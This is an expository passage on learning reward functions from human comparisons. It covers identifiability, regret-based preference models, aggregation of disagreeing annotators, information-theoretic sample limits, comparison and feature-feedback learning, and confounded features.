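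The question is harder for an agent that takes many steps, because people compare whole recordings of its behaviour while the reward function has to score each step. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which changes to a reward function leave the comparisons unchanged. It covers noiseless teachers, who always prefer the recording with the higher total reward, and noisy teachers, who choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

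| Teacher | Recordings compared | What unlimited comparisons leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Any part of a run, of any length | Rewards for steps that can't happen |
| Noisy | Complete runs from a starting position | Rewards for steps the agent can't reach; bonuses that cancel out over every run |
| Noiseless | Any part of a run, of any length | The scale of the rewards, and in some environments almost everything except their order; steps that can't happen |
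| Noiseless | Complete runs from a starting position | At least the scale, bonuses that cancel out, and steps the agent can't reach |

If an agent gains three points when it enters a room and loses them when it leaves, for example, the bonus cancels out. Adding this kind of bonus to the reward is called potential shaping, and it doesn't change which policies are best.

A teacher who makes mistakes provides more information than one who doesn't. Mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward between two options grows, so a learner can infer the size of the difference from how often the teacher makes them. If the teacher never makes mistakes, the learner can infer only the order of the rewards.

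Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example with a safe option worth 0 and a risky option that has an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. If a win is worth 11, the risky option is worth 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If a win is worth 9, the risky option is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should play safe. In both cases, a noiseless teacher prefers a recording of a win to one of the safe option, and the safe option to a loss, so no number of these comparisons can show which option is better.

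If the teacher is noisy, the learner can tell whether a win is worth more than 10 by checking whether she chooses a win over the safe option more often than she chooses the safe option over a loss. If every ten points of reward count as one point in the Bradley-Terry formula, she prefers safety to a loss 73% of the time. She prefers a win to safety 75% of the time if the win is worth 11, and 71% if it is worth 9. If each point of reward counts in full, she mistakenly chooses safety over a win only 2 times in 100,000 if the win is worth 11, and 12 times in 100,000 if it is worth 9. The value of a win is still identifiable, but the learner would need a very large number of comparisons to find it.

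This extra information comes entirely from the assumed pattern of mistakes. Suppose the teacher is sometimes distracted and picks the wrong recording one time in ten for every pair, however large the difference. A Bradley-Terry fit would place the safe option exactly halfway between a win and a loss. The learner would then rate the risky and safe options as equally good, whatever a win is really worth. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume the data come from the process the learner expects, and that this is unlikely to hold perfectly in practice.

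Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward function will be used. If the agent will act in the same environment that appears in the recordings, every reward function that fits a noisy teacher's comparisons has the same best policies. Noiseless comparisons may not be enough to identify those policies when outcomes depend on chance, as in the risky option. In a new environment, the ambiguity can matter even with noisy comparisons, because steps that were impossible before may become possible, and the teacher's choices provide no evidence about the rewards for those steps.

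### Judging the result or the decisions

A teacher might also judge a recording by something other than the reward the agent collected in it. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones. When nothing depends on chance, the formula is:

regret = value of the starting position − (reward collected + value of the final position)

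The value of a position is the total reward the best policy would collect from there onwards.

Suppose a delivery robot loses one point for every step until it reaches its destination, which is five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another two steps away. It collects −2 in both, so a model based on collected reward predicts that people will be evenly split. The starting position is worth −5. The first clip ends at a position worth −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0. The second ends at a position worth −7, so its regret is 4. Using minus the regret as the score in the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% chance that a person will prefer the first clip.

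The two accounts can also predict opposite choices. In one example from Knox and colleagues, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In another clip, a car avoids a crash and only scrapes the wall. The first car has collected more reward, since only the second has been penalized for damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second clip.

Regret resembles the advantage that MacGlashan's COACH method uses, but regret compares the agent's actions with the best policy instead of the agent's current one. When outcomes depend on chance, it uses their average value, so luck doesn't affect the judgement. In the example with the risky option, a person who judged by regret would prefer the risky choice if a win were worth 11, even in a recording where the agent lost. Her choices would show without noise which option is better.

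Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of all possible clips of a given length identify the best policies, whether or not the choices are noisy. The clips with the least regret contain only the best actions, so the top-ranked clips show what the agent should do in every situation.

If people judge clips by collected reward, their preferences may not determine the best policies, and noiseless choices are only one of the reasons. Another is that preferences between equally long clips stay the same when a constant is added to the reward at every step. In the delivery task, adding two points per step turns a penalty of 1 into a reward of 1, so the best policy becomes to avoid the destination forever. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that teachers also compare clips of different lengths, even a single step with an empty recording. A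 third reason is that comparisons between single-step clips, as in the best-known uses with language models, don't determine how much future rewards should count.

To see how real people judge, Knox and colleagues asked participants on Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of clips showing a van on a grid of 100 cells. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, with smaller costs and rewards along the way. Participants learned these rules by playing before they compared clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

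They measured how well each account predicted choices it had not been fitted to, using the same loss as for reward models. Guessing gave a loss of 0.69, collected reward 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices people made. Regret predicted choices better than collected reward but left most of the variation unexplained. For pairs with the same difference in collected reward, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more.

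The team also trained policies on these preferences. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced a nearly optimal policy more often than the collected-reward model. With about 180 or more, both always produced one, though the regret model usually did slightly better. The team had gathered part of the data specifically to improve the collected-reward model's performance. Without that part, that model did worse than a policy that acts at random.

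Regret is harder to use because the learner has to estimate the best policy for every reward function it considers. It also requires a teacher who can recognise good decisions, which may be unrealistic when the agent is more skilled than she is. The choice between the two accounts may not matter for a single answer from a chatbot, because they make the same predictions when both recordings start from the same place and run to the end, and chance plays no part. Their predictions can differ for parts of a longer task or a conversation that continues.

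### Pooling people who disagree

The results so far concern a single teacher, but a reward model usually learns from many annotators and treats their disagreements as noise. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer beats each of the others.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
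|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but if annotators compare every pair equally often, B wins the most comparisons overall. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives B a score about 0.3 higher than A's and predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this happens in general. With unlimited data, a separate score for each answer and evenly sampled pairs, the fit ranks answers by their average win rate, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. If an answer's predicted total of wins were below its actual total, raising its score would reduce the loss,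 so at the best fit the two totals must be equal. An answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted total, so the scores rank the answers by their actual totals.

Small decisions about the data can change the winner, even if nobody's opinion changes. In the example, A comes first if annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, because the fit gives more weight to that pair. A also comes first if the developer replaces each split verdict with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers do this, and that it produces a different voting rule, Copeland, which counts the majority contests each answer wins.

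Adding a near-copy that nobody ranks first can also change the order of the other answers. Suppose the language model writes a clumsy paraphrase of A, which everyone ranks just below A. The paraphrase gives A an extra win in every ranking but gives B an extra win in only 40% of them. The totals become 2.2 for A and 1.8 for B, so A moves ahead of B. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to define how similar two answers must be to count as close.

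These examples score each answer independently, but real reward models compute all scores from shared parameters. According to Halpern and colleagues, a reward model with one weight per feature can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so training may get a unanimous pair wrong to fit the others better.

It isn't obvious that A should win. The Borda count favours widely acceptable answers, and nobody ranks B last, whereas 40% of annotators rank A last. Critics object that the rule can reward bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. To decide between A and B, one would want to know how strongly each group feels, but comparisons reveal little about this.

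Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a college advice chatbot that learns from its users. They ask whether the chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance. It is worth −1 to them and 20 to the other 20% of users. Mentioning the grant is then worth 3.2 on average, yet 80% of users prefer an answer without it. The comparisons would be the same if the information were worth only 2 to low-income students, but then leaving it out would be better on average.

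The users' income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that when there is hidden context, no method can, in general, work out from comparisons which answer has the highest average value, even with unlimited data. The standard fit finds the right order if the disagreement is similar for every answer, as it might be when annotators are careless, but it fails when some answers matter much more to some people than to others.

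Annotators may also have a reason to lie. In the three-answer example, the 60% who like A best could say that they prefer C to B. B's total would then fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and C's would rise only to 1.0, so A would win with 1.2.

### Keeping the disagreement

One response is to learn a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators compared answers for helpfulness in one half and for harmlessness in the other. When a reward model is trained on both halves, its training data doesn't include which criterion the annotator used. They measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully.

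| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, average of a range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Trained on both, low end of a range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking answers by the low end of the learned range, where an answer that is helpful but harmful scores badly. Learning the range didn't help by itself. Under this ranking, any answer that people disagree about ranks lower, which is sensible for instructions on making weapons but might also exclude information about the Pell Grant.

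The range is itself hard to identify. One version of the method describes each answer's scores by an average and a spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't identify both in models of this kind. It solves this by collecting two extra judgements about each answer, one on whether its value exceeds a lower threshold and one on whether it exceeds a higher threshold. These absolute judgements provide information that comparisons lack.

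Other methods model the annotators separately. The simplest version, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, gives each annotator a different reliability. This reduces the influence of careless annotators but still assumes that everyone wants the same thing. A second approach sorts annotators into groups and fits a reward model to each. Developers can then train the policy to maximise the score of the worst-off group, which protects minorities from being outvoted. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that such methods rely on stable, coherent groups, which may not exist. Finding the worst-off group also requires comparing the levels of different groups' scores, which pairwise preferences don't determine.

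A third approach fits a reward function to each person, usually by adding a few personal parameters to a shared model. Training such a model often requires a record of who made each choice, which many data sets lack. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) is an attempt to adapt an agent to individual users when the training data are anonymous.

Recording who made each choice can preserve information that is lost when choices are pooled. If annotators choose each of two answers half the time, they may all be indifferent, or they may be split into two groups with strong opposing preferences. One choice from each person can't distinguish these cases. If everyone answered the same question twice, people with strong preferences would repeat their choices, while indifferent people would do so only about half the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under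 fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify how preferences are distributed in the population. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strong their preferences are.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues also describe, doesn't use scores. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons with any other policy's answers. In the three-answer example, that policy would always produce A, which beats both others. If majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy would mix the three answers. The method therefore doesn't force circular preferences into a ranking, but it also doesn't account for who is in the minority or how much they care.

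A developer who models the disagreement still has to decide what the chatbot will do. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that training can account for diverse opinions and still select a single answer where several would have been acceptable. Some recorded choices may not express an opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes have no preference until someone asks them, or pick an answer without ever forming one. A personal reward model fitted to those choices would represent a preference that the annotator doesn't have.

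## How many answers a learner needs

The identifiability results assume unlimited comparisons, but developers pay for every answer, so they also need to know how many are enough. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, and picking one model out of N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits, so finding the right model among a very large number of candidates can take many comparisons.

Suppose the agronomist's software measures 800 features of each photograph and has to determine which ones matter. There are 2^800 possible combinations, so she would have to answer at least 800 questions, and her answers still wouldn't determine the size of any weight. Even a small neural network may have 5,000 weights. If each weight takes 8 bits to store, singling out one network takes 40,000 bits, or about 44 hours of comparisons at four seconds each.

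### Answers that are sometimes wrong

The number rises if the teacher makes mistakes. When she answers correctly with probability p, and her mistakes are independent of each other, the limit is:

bits per answer = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

Claude Shannon derived this kind of limit in 1948 for messages sent over noisy lines. The table shows the limit for a learner that needs 10 bits, enough to identify one rule among 1,024.

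| Correct answers | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers for 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 15 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 53 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 345 |

These are minimums, and a simple procedure will need far more. Suppose the learner asks each of ten yes-or-no questions several times and takes the majority answer. If the teacher is right 75% of the time, the learner must ask each question 23 times, for a total of 230 answers, to have a 95% chance of getting all ten right.

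Mistakes in people's answers can help a learner that has unlimited comparisons, but they mostly hurt one that has only a limited number, because comparing two nearly equal options provides little information about which is better.

Developers rarely know how often annotators are right, but they can measure how often annotators agree. In the study by Tripathi and colleagues, students who judged the same paper twice gave the same verdict in 89.7% of cases. If their mistakes were independent, each verdict was right about 95% of the time and conveyed at most 0.7 bits. Their true accuracy may be lower, because a student can make the same mistake twice. The students were also judging relevance, and comparisons may be harder or easier. Similarly, if two annotators agree on 75% of pairs and make independent mistakes, each is right about 85% of the time. At that accuracy, 10 bits take at least 26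 answers, compared with 53 if each annotator were right only 75% of the time.

Some developers assume an error rate without measuring it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on people's comparisons of short video clips and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers would be right by luck, so under this assumption people are right at most 95% of the time.

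### What a learner knows before it asks

The learner in the agronomist's case needs 800 bits because it treats all combinations of features as equally likely. If it instead expects only one feature in 100 to matter (a sparse prior), it needs about 65 bits on average. This reduction depends on the prior being roughly right. If 400 of the 800 features turn out to matter, the same learner needs about 2,660 bits, because it initially gave that combination an extremely low probability.

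The learner may not need to find the exact rule. If 1,024 candidate rules fall into 16 groups, and the rules in each group make the same predictions on every plant the agronomist will photograph, 4 bits are enough to identify the right group. Similarly, many different settings of a neural network's weights produce nearly the same behaviour, which is one reason why counting the weights overstates what the network has to learn.

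A good representation can reduce the number of labels needed even further. Suppose software must sort 1,024 plants into healthy and diseased. Without information connecting one plant to another, it needs a label for every plant. If it can measure the brown area on the leaves, and the diseased plants are those above some threshold, there are only 1,025 possible ways to divide the plants, so about 10 bits are enough to identify the right one. Each label then settles many other cases, because if one plant is diseased, every plant with more brown area is too.

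The learner needs so few answers only if it chooses its questions well. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) describe the standard method for finding a threshold in *Active classification with comparison queries*. The learner gets labels for the two extremes, then repeatedly for the middle of the interval where the answer changes. For 1,024 plants, this takes at most 12 labels. If 100 randomly chosen plants were labelled instead, about 20 plants around the threshold would still be uncertain on average.

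All of these methods work within the limit of one bit per answer. A prior or a representation reduces the number of bits the learner needs, and carefully chosen questions bring each answer closer to a full bit.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues' best-known result looks like a counterexample. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips without a hand-written reward function. People compared clips one to two seconds long, and the robot trained on a reward model fitted to their choices. New clips came from the robot's latest attempts, so people could correct weaknesses in the reward model as the robot began to exploit them.

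DeepMind (2017) put the total at around 900 pieces of feedback, while OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* described it as 900 bits. These measures differ because an answer can convey more or less than one bit. People could also say that the clips were equally good, and a choice among three answers can convey up to 1.58 bits. If they always chose a clip, and answered at random 10% of the time, 900 answers conveyed at most about 640 bits. In the experiments with paid contractors, an average answer took three to five seconds, so 900 would take 45 to 75 minutes.

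The backflip result refutes the idea that a learner needs as many bits of feedback as it takes to store its reward model. It also shows that people can teach a behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula. It doesn't contradict the counting argument, because 900 reliable two-way answers could distinguish about 10^271 candidates. It would do so only if the learner had needed more information than those answers could carry, and nobody has shown that it did.

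Much of what the robot learned came from sources other than human feedback. The simulator determined which movements were physically possible, and the robot practised far more than anyone watched. Across their experiments, Christiano and colleagues asked for feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. The standard of success was also loose, since many different movements count as a backflip.

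The number 900 is therefore specific to this learner and this way of judging success. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) tested Christiano's method with 350 human comparisons. The robot was supposed to do as many backflips as possible in eight seconds, and it did one. That paper was promoting a competing method, so it may not have used the best possible version of Christiano's.

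*Preference Transformer* (2023) used only 300 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to flip twice in a single jump. Its reward model could use the history of the jump, including the number of rotations so far. An agent trained with a reward model that scored each moment separately failed to learn the task. A moment in the second rotation can look just like one in the first, so that model could not represent what people were asking for, and more comparisons would not have fixed this.

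Better clips can also make each answer more useful. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so people find it hard to say which of two clips is better. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lets the agent explore before people give any feedback. While exploring, the agent receives a reward for reaching positions unlike those it has already visited, so the first clips people see are more varied. Whenever the reward model changes, the system also rescores all the agent's stored experience, so each new answer affects what the agent learns from its past behavior. Lee and colleagues report that both steps substantially reduced the feedback their agents needed.

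Choosing which questions to ask is less dependable. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it worked worse than picking pairs at random in some tasks.

### Labels and comparisons for a linear classifier

A learner that could ask any yes-or-no question about the rule could halve the number of candidate rules with each question. Kane and colleagues point out that this freedom is useless in practice, because a person has to be able to answer the questions. They cite experiments from 1992 in which algorithms that could ask too wide a range of questions performed poorly. Their learner asks only for labels and comparisons. In their example of restaurant recommendations, a label records whether someone liked a restaurant, and a comparison shows which of two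 she liked more.

The classifier in the study is a linear model with an added constant, and it assigns the label according to whether the score is positive. With two features, the boundary between the categories is a straight line.

Learning from labels alone can be very inefficient, even when the learner chooses the examples. Suppose the agronomist's plants form a circle when plotted by two features, and the boundary separates a single diseased plant from the healthy ones. Each "healthy" label rules out only the plant it describes, so the learner may have to ask about nearly all of them to find the diseased one.

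Comparisons provide the missing hint, because they show which of two healthy plants is closer to being diseased. By following these answers, the learner can work out in which direction disease increases. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, show why with one line of algebra. If w stands for the weights and b for the constant, then:

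score of x − score of y = (w·x + b) − (w·y + b) = w·(x − y)

The constant cancels out, so a comparison of x and y is equivalent to a label on the difference x − y for a classifier with no constant. An efficient way to learn such classifiers from chosen labels already existed for many common distributions of data. Comparisons alone can determine the direction of w but not the constant b, just as they can't fix the overall level of a reward model's scores. Once the learner can put the plants in order, it can use a few labels to find the boundary between healthy and diseased by repeated halving, as with the brown area.

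For two features, Kane and colleagues give a simple algorithm that uses both kinds of question. In each round, the learner:

1. picks 30 unlabelled points at random and asks for their labels
2. uses up to 30 comparisons to find the point in each category that is closest to the boundary
3. labels every other point whose category follows from these answers.

To see how a category can follow from the answers, suppose q is the positive point closest to the boundary, and p and r are two other positive points. Both score at least as high as q, so moving from q towards either one can't lower the score. Any point the learner can reach from q by combining moves in those two directions must also be positive. A round has a probability of at least one half of determining the categories of at least half the remaining points.

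For a million points, this takes about 40 rounds and 2,400 questions on average, whereas labels alone could require nearly a million in the worst case. For a thousand points, the same calculation gives about 1,200 questions, so the learner might as well ask for every label. The advantage comes from the slow growth of log n, which makes up for the number of questions in each round only when the collection is large.

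With three or more features, the guarantee disappears. Kane and colleagues prove that some sets of n points require a number of questions proportional to n, even with both labels and comparisons. They recover roughly log n under either of two conditions:

- **Short descriptions.** If each point takes at most B bits to write down, the number of questions grows roughly as B × log n. For points made of 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible examples, and labels alone could require all of them. With comparisons, the number grows roughly as the square of 20, or 400, multiplied by constants and smaller factors.
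- **A margin.** If no point lies too close to the boundary, the number grows roughly as d × log(ρ/γ) × log n, where d is the number of features, ρ is the size of the largest point and γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest one. Because γ appears inside a logarithm, even a tiny gap can be enough.

A margin doesn't help if the number of features grows with the number of points. Kane and colleagues construct a set of n points, each with n + 1 features, that has a comfortable margin but still requires about n questions.

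Hopkins and colleagues avoid these worst cases by making assumptions about how the data are distributed, and they allow a small error rate ε instead of requiring perfect labels. The table shows their results for points spread evenly through a ball. The last column, calculated from their growth rates, shows how much more data a learner with ten features needs when the permitted error falls from 1% to 0.01%.

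| Feedback | Growth in examples or questions | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, random examples | d/ε | 100 times |
| Labels, chosen examples | At least (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) | At least 43 times |
| Labels and comparisons, random examples | At least 1/ε | About 100 times |
| Labels and comparisons, chosen examples | About d × log(1/ε) | About 2 times |

Comparisons barely help when the examples are random. If the boundary cuts off a small sliver of the ball and no example falls inside it, every example gets the same label, and the comparisons are the same as they would be without the sliver. To benefit much from comparisons, the learner has to use them to choose which examples to ask about next.

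The last row, which combines labels and comparisons, is also close to the best that any yes-or-no questions could achieve. An earlier result that Hopkins and colleagues cite shows that learning such a classifier takes at least about d × log(1/ε) answers, whatever the questions are. This limit comes from the number of bits the learner needs, as in the counting argument.

The difference is even larger for a learner that must never be wrong but may say "I don't know". With ten features, cutting its "I don't know" answers from 1% to 0.01% takes at least a billion times as many chosen labels, but only about four times as many questions if it can also use comparisons.

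All these results assume that the teacher's answers are always right and that a linear rule fits them. A learner that narrows down the boundary by halving asks about increasingly similar cases, on which people make the most mistakes.

Comparisons of chatbot answers differ in that the annotator compares two outputs for the same prompt. Yona, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Label Comparisons*, study a simpler version in which the learner has to find the best of k labels for each example. They prove that in passive learning, comparing every pair of labels for the learner may, in the worst case, help it no more than naming only the best label.

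The result changes if the learner chooses the comparisons. Suppose the agronomist assigns plants to ten growth stages according to height. There are 45 pairs of stages, but only the nine adjacent pairs share a boundary. A learner that knows the order can use comparisons to locate each boundary by repeated halving. A learner that instead searched for the best label for each plant would need nine comparisons per plant.

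### Naming the difference

The one-bit limit applies only to answers with two possibilities. If the agronomist names the one feature out of 800 that matters, her answer can convey up to 9.6 bits. Such an answer can also be easier to give than a general rule, because she can point out a difference between two examples without defining either category.

In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues turned this idea into a precise protocol. The learner predicts the label of each new example and shows an earlier example with that label as its reason. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and names a feature that distinguishes the two examples; otherwise she does nothing. In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025), Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato give the example of a learner that calls a horse a zebra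 and shows an earlier picture of a zebra. The teacher replies that the animal is a horse because it has no stripes.

Dasgupta and colleagues assume only that the examples fall into m groups, each with a single label, and that one feature separates any two groups with different labels. Several groups can share a label, as land mammals and marine mammals do. The named feature has to separate the whole group containing the new example from the whole group containing the earlier one. It doesn't have to define the label, so "no stripes" can be the named feature for a horse even though most animals have no stripes.

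The learner builds a list of rules from the features the teacher names. Suppose the animals are zebras, horses, tigers and lions, and a zebra comes first. "Zebra" then becomes the default answer when no rule fits. If more than one rule fits, this learner uses the oldest one.

| New animal | Prediction | Correction | Change to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | Zebra | Horse, no stripes | New rule: no stripes → horse |
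| Tiger | Zebra | Tiger, eats meat | New rule: eats meat → tiger |
| Lion | Horse | Lion, eats meat | Horse rule now also requires "doesn't eat meat" |
| Lion | Tiger | Lion, no stripes | Tiger rule now also requires "stripes" |
| Lion | Zebra | Lion, eats meat | New rule: eats meat → lion |

After these five mistakes, the learner classifies all four animals correctly. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that it makes at most m² mistakes, which is 16 here. Every mistake adds one condition, either by starting a rule or by extending one. A rule always fits the group it came from, so the learner never creates two rules for the same group, and there are at most m rules. Each condition added to an existing rule permanently excludes at least one other group, so no rule has more than m conditions.

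The bound doesn't depend on the number of available features. The software could record the colour of the grass and a million other details of each picture, and none of them would enter a rule unless the teacher named it. If she uses only k different features, the bound falls to k × m.

In a small test, the learner classified 101 animals into seven categories using 21 features. A program acted as the teacher and picked at random among the features that separated each pair of animals. In the run that Dasgupta and colleagues show, the learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly.

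Labels alone can't provide the same guarantee. Bar Oz and colleagues give an example in which one feature determines the label and the learner doesn't know which. With feature feedback, the teacher names the feature after the learner's first mistake, and the learner makes no more. With labels alone, a learner choosing among 1,024 features can make ten mistakes before it finds the right one, or about 20 with a million features. If there are infinitely many features, an opponent who picks the examples can make the learner fail every time, because infinitely many features will always fit the labels so far.

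The rules in this protocol are combinations of "and" and "or". Dasgupta and colleagues note that, in general, learning such rules from labels alone has proved computationally intractable. Even if the labels contain enough information to identify the rule, no known method can find it in a reasonable time.

The guarantee holds only if the learner can check every new example for a named feature. That is easy in a table with a column called "stripes", but a system given only pixels first has to learn what stripes look like. The bound on mistakes also grows with the square of the number of groups, so a learner could still make 90,000 mistakes on a concept with 300 groups.

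### Naming words that predict a label

People can also name features that indicate a label, without comparing two examples. Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, consider an annotator who labels an article "politics" and highlights the word "filibuster". They give two mathematical accounts of how such highlighting helps the learner.

One way to use the features an annotator names is to reduce a linear classifier's penalty on their weights, which is equivalent to scaling up those features as Raghavan and colleagues did. Poulis and Dasgupta prove that this gives a tighter upper limit on the classifier's error. Suppose irrelevant words make up 99% of the squared length of each article's list of word counts. If the annotator names every relevant word and the learner divides the influence of the irrelevant words by 100, the main term in the limit shrinks as much as it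 would with 50 times as many articles. This guarantee covers the worst case, so the actual saving could be quite different.

But "filibuster" is a rare word, so changing its penalty affects few articles. The other account therefore treats each article as a mixture of topics, some of which predict a label. When the annotator highlights "filibuster", the learner treats the highlight as evidence that the topics behind the word indicate politics, which also affects articles that never mention a filibuster. The number of labelled articles the learner needs grows with the number of predictive topics, but only with the logarithm of the total number of topics. Even finding an assignment of labels to topics that could have produced the data is NP-hard from labels alone, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

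The learner represents articles by topic, so if its topics are too broad, one highlighted word can change how it classifies articles the annotator would have treated differently. Poulis and Dasgupta's guarantee holds only if the same false association doesn't keep recurring.

### Teachers who make mistakes

The m² bound assumes a perfect teacher and concepts without exceptions. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, allow up to k exceptions, which may be errors or awkward cases such as the platypus. They prove that if a learner treats every exception as an extra group, a single exception can require as many new groups as there are features. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the m² growth rate even with a perfect teacher, so the extra groups would greatly increase the number of answers needed.

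Their algorithm adds a feature to a rule only after the teacher has named it several times, and it deletes rules that are corrected too often. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) presents a simpler method with a better guarantee. It follows the original algorithm but deletes any rule that reaches m conditions, since a sound rule always has fewer. It makes at most m(m − 1) + mk mistakes. With ten groups (m) and five exceptions (k), that is 140, compared with 915 for the earlier method if all five exceptions might involve the same feature.

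Each exception can still cause up to m mistakes. If every group has its own label, another of Sabato's algorithms makes at most 2m(m − 1) + 6k mistakes in expectation, so each exception adds only six to the bound. For ten groups, this guarantee is better only when there are more than 22 exceptions.

Bar Oz and colleagues asked whether a teacher's errors are always this manageable when the explanations don't have to follow the pattern of m groups. Suppose the best algorithm makes at most D mistakes with a perfect teacher. If the teacher's feedback is wrong in up to k rounds, the learner can start again each time it makes D + 1 mistakes, which limits the total to (k + 1)D + k. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that for some kinds of teacher, no algorithm can do much better. With D = 10 and k = 5, the limit is 65 mistakes, and with those teachers any algorithm can be forced to make at least 53.

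Learning from labels alone is less sensitive to the teacher's errors. If a learner would make at most D mistakes with correct labels, k wrong labels add about k more, plus a term that grows with the square root of k × D. As the teacher's errors accumulate, the learner ends up making only slightly more mistakes than she does. Bar Oz and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee this for feature feedback in general.

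Their proof uses an idea from secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that splits a message into pieces that reveal nothing until someone has enough of them. In their construction, the teacher's explanations reveal the rule only after the learner has received D of them about the same earlier example. If the teacher mislabeled that example, all D explanations are useless, and the learner can't detect this until it has made D mistakes. Human teachers are unlikely to give explanations this way, and Sabato's bound shows that the problem is much less severe for concepts made of m groups.

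## Choices that do not show which feature mattered

A learner can receive any number of correct answers and still learn the wrong rule. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison, one recording shows the arm picking up a large red box and the other a small blue one. The teacher always prefers the large box, but her choices fit a preference for red boxes just as well.

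Colour is a confounded feature here, meaning that it varies together with the feature the teacher cares about, so the data can't separate them. The bench in the agronomist's photographs was another. Suppose the reward model scores a recording like this, where "large" and "red" are each 1 if true of the box and 0 if not:

score = a × large + b × red

One candidate reward function has a = 3 and b = 0, so only size matters. Another has a = 0 and b = 3, so only colour matters. The table shows how often the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the teacher will choose the larger box.

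| Comparison | Size rule | Colour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large red and small blue | 95% | 95% |
| Large blue and small red | 95% | 5% |
| Large red and small red | 95% | 50% |

All the comparisons she has answered are like the first row, where the scores differ by a + b. A million more would give a very precise estimate of that sum but no information about how to divide it between size and colour. As with the leaf and bench rules, the prior alone determines whether the learner favours size or colour. A single choice of a large blue box over a small red one would raise the odds in favour of the size rule about twentyfold. Choosing a large red box over a small red one would nearly double them.

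The ambiguity remains only because of which pairs the teacher saw, and it affects what the robot should do when a large blue box stands next to a small red one. Noise isn't the cause, because this teacher makes no mistakes. Having too few comparisons usually leads to errors on new pairs of the same kind, but both rules predict those pairs perfectly. The ambiguity also differs from the reward invariances that Skalse and colleagues describe, which remain however many comparisons the teacher makes.

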